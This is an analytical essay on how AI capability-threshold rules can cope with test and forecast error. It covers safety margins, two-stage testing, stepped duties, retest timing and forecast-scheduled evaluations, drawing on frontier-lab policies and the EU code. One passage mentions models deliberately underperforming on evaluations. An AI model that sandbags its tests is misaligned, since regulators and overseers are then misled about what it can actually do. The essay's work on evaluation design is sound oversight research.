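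The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept only the requirement that a model be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, the wording that decided the case of Claude Opus 4. Leaving the safety margin unquantified avoids false precision but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company has kept to it. The EU's code is more demanding, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, because it requires developers to quantify their safety margin and allow for gaps in their tests.

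A bad estimate of σ does more damage than a bad estimate of k, because the margin is proportional to σ. If the regulator assumes σ is 8.2 points and it is actually 16.4, a model just below the margin has a 26% chance of belonging above the threshold, rather than the intended 10%, as if k had been set to about 3.

Bias causes a similar problem, because the formula, like the guide, assumes forecasts are already corrected for known systematic errors. If forecasts are 7 points too low, as they were on average in the AI 2025 survey, and are left uncorrected, a model just below the margin has about a one-in-three chance of belonging above the threshold.

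A regulator with little data can compensate with a wider margin. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory that tests farm animals for a banned steroid estimates its measurement error from only ten samples. It therefore uses a fat-tailed curve, which raises its multiplier from 1.64 to 1.83. The AI 2025 survey provides only four percentage scores, so the same adjustment raises the multiplier for k = 9 from 1.28 to 1.64. For a scatter of 10 points, the margin grows from about 13 points to 16.

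However, a wider margin reduces false negatives only by adding false positives, while a better measurement reduces both. In one example OIML calculates, making the measurement five times as precise cuts wrongful acceptances from 0.1% to 0.04% and wrongful rejections from 1.5% to 0.07%.

### A cheap test first, then a careful one

Precise tests are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for models that a cheap test has flagged. Suppose the threshold is again 60%, with k = 9 and one model for every four points. A quick 37-question test has a sampling error of about 8.2 points, so it flags every model that scores at least 49.5%. Flagged models then take a 200-question test, which has a sampling error of 3.5 points, and the duties apply only to those that score at least 55.5% on it.

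With both tests, the expected number of false positives falls from 2.7 to 0.9. The expected number of false negatives rises only from 0.10 to 0.14, because either test can now miss a dangerous model. These figures hold only if the two tests make independent errors. If both use the same contaminated questions, the careful test will mostly make the same errors as the quick one.

The cutoff for the quick test should be low, because nobody will retest the models that pass it. The steroid laboratory sets its cutoff high instead. The legal limit is 2.00 micrograms per liter, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only from 2.37, so that it can be 95% sure the sample is over the limit. That is fair to farmers, but it would be a poor way to look for dangerous models. Quick tests of AI models also tend to underestimate what the models can do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness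 Framework* notes that OpenAI regards the result of any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound.

Several existing schemes have two stages. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases and expert-led "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

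Compute can also serve as the first stage, as its defenders propose. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which a contaminant must exceed a certain concentration before the agency does a thorough assessment.

Two-stage testing needs only a rough estimate of σ for the quick test. If the regulator overestimates it, some harmless models take an unnecessary second test. Underestimating it is worse, because a model that the quick test misses never gets the second one.

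Confirmation can take longer than a fast release schedule allows, as the slow laboratory trial with novices showed. Anthropic (2026) gives such delays as one reason its models remain in a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where they pass most of the quick tests but passing them doesn't prove that the models are dangerous.

A rule could impose precautions as soon as a quick test suggests the model is over the line, then lift them if a more careful test clears it. Heim and Koessler recommend allowing this, and OpenAI took the first step with GPT-6 Astra when it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities. If the careful test takes three months, the precautions apply to a harmless model for three months instead of its whole life. But if the developer replaces its models every two months, each result comes after the model has been replaced. The result is then mainly useful for showing whether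 the quick test reads too high or too low, which helps with the next model.

**Precaution can become routine.** If every new model gets the label "cannot rule out", no one can use the label to pick out the models to worry about. Anthropic found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade the rest of the industry to act. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules can lead to a box-ticking attitude.

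A regulator can guard against this by carefully testing models inside the margin and recording how many belong above the threshold. With k = 9, a correct σ and evenly spread readings, about 27% of them should. If tests of a dozen such models find none that belong above the threshold, the margin is probably too wide, since that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If most of them belong above the threshold, the readings are probably too low.

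### Duties that rise in steps

When a rule has a single threshold, any mistake about which side a model falls on has large consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is similarly strict about its highest level, "Critical". If a model reaches it before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the company must halt further development. When so much depends on one decision, the people who make it have a strong reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

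Suppose the full duties cost $5 million a year per model. With one threshold at 60% and no margin, the example above has 1.6 expected misclassifications, so about $8 million of duties are misplaced. Now divide the duties into five steps of $1 million each, at 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. If models are evenly spread across this range, each step also has 1.6 expected misclassifications, for a total of about eight, but each involves only $1 million.

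The total is still about $8 million, so steps don't make a rule more accurate on average, but they do replace a few large mistakes with many small ones. This is usually an improvement, because a start-up can survive an unnecessary $1 million bill more easily than a $5 million one, and a dangerous model with most of its safeguards is safer than one with none. Developers also have less reason to aim just below a threshold if crossing it costs them little.

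Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's nuclear regulator uses two limits. It considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Neither verdict applies automatically in the hundredfold range between these limits, so a modest error in the estimated risk is unlikely to change one verdict into the other.

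Some safeguards are hard to divide into steps, though. Partial protection against theft may be worth very little, because a thief needs only one way in and a developer can't get a stolen model back. The order of duties therefore matters. Heim and Koessler suggest attaching cheap, provisional duties to crude measurements and costly, definitive ones to better measurements. For example, reporting and extra testing could start at 40%, while expensive security would not be required until a careful test had been done. In discussing its threshold for automated research, Anthropic similarly says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards.

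Regulators can design the steps without a good estimate of σ. If σ is twice as large as expected, there will be twice as many mistakes, but most will still be small.

### When to test again

A test result goes out of date as the developer improves the model or builds a new one, so the margin has to cover the growth in capability expected before the next test as well as the measurement error.

If scores rise by 30 points a year and the developer tests every six months, the margin needs 15 points for growth. A 200-question test adds 4.5 points for sampling error with k = 9, so a rule with a threshold of 60% should take effect at 40.5%. With tests every three months, it could take effect at 48%, which would restrict fewer harmless models. But the best score on FrontierMath rose by 53 points in about nine months. At that rate, a rule with six-month testing would have to take effect at about 20%,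 and no sensible margin is that large.

Frequent testing can also make tests less thorough. Anthropic first required tests every three months, and it once finished three days late. Anthropic says the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A shorter interval can therefore cause the false negatives it is meant to prevent. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring quick tests often and careful ones only after an alarm.

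The 2024 version of the policy also required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, if that came before the six months were up. If training compute grows 4.6-fold and efficiency improves threefold each year, effective compute quadruples in a little over six months. A typical developer would then reach both triggers at about the same time, but an unusually fast one would reach the compute trigger first.

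Anthropic's version from July 2026 relies more on the company's judgment. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. For models it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Relying on judgment avoids the problems of measuring effective compute, but a company that underestimates its new model may conclude that it doesn't need a new analysis.

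The EU's code allows several triggers for its lighter tests, including time, training compute, development stage and the compute a model uses to answer. A regulator can set these intervals without knowing σ, but it needs a rough estimate, preferably a pessimistic one, of how fast capabilities could grow.

### Use forecasts to schedule tests

An error in a forecast does much less damage if the forecast determines only when to test a model, rather than when legal duties begin. Suppose a developer's best model scores 35%, the threshold is 60%, and scores have been rising by 30 points a year. The trend reaches 60% in ten months. If the duties begin on that date but progress turns out to be twice as fast, the developer's models will already have been above the threshold for five months.

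If the regulator instead schedules a test for when the trend reaches 49.5%, the test happens after just under six months. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the models will have crossed the threshold less than a month before the test. If progress is slower than expected, the developer will have tested too early, which is a minor mistake. The regulator should also set a maximum interval between tests, so that a forecast can bring a test forward but can't postpone it indefinitely.

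Duties based on measured results depend on the error in the test, which is usually smaller and better understood than the error in a forecast. A regulator can calculate sampling error from the number of questions, but can estimate forecasting error only from past forecasts, which are few. Contamination and weak elicitation still need separate treatment. When a model is suspected of deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's framework proposes either better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

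Triggers based on measured capability may come too late if safeguards take a long time to build. A developer that starts work on its filters only after a model fails a test must either delay the release or release the model without them. The regulator can avoid this by letting forecasts trigger preparation as well as testing. In its code, the European Commission already asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. If developers used the early end of that range to decide when to start building safeguards, some would finish months before they needed them, but that isn't much of a loss for a company that expects to keep releasing stronger models.
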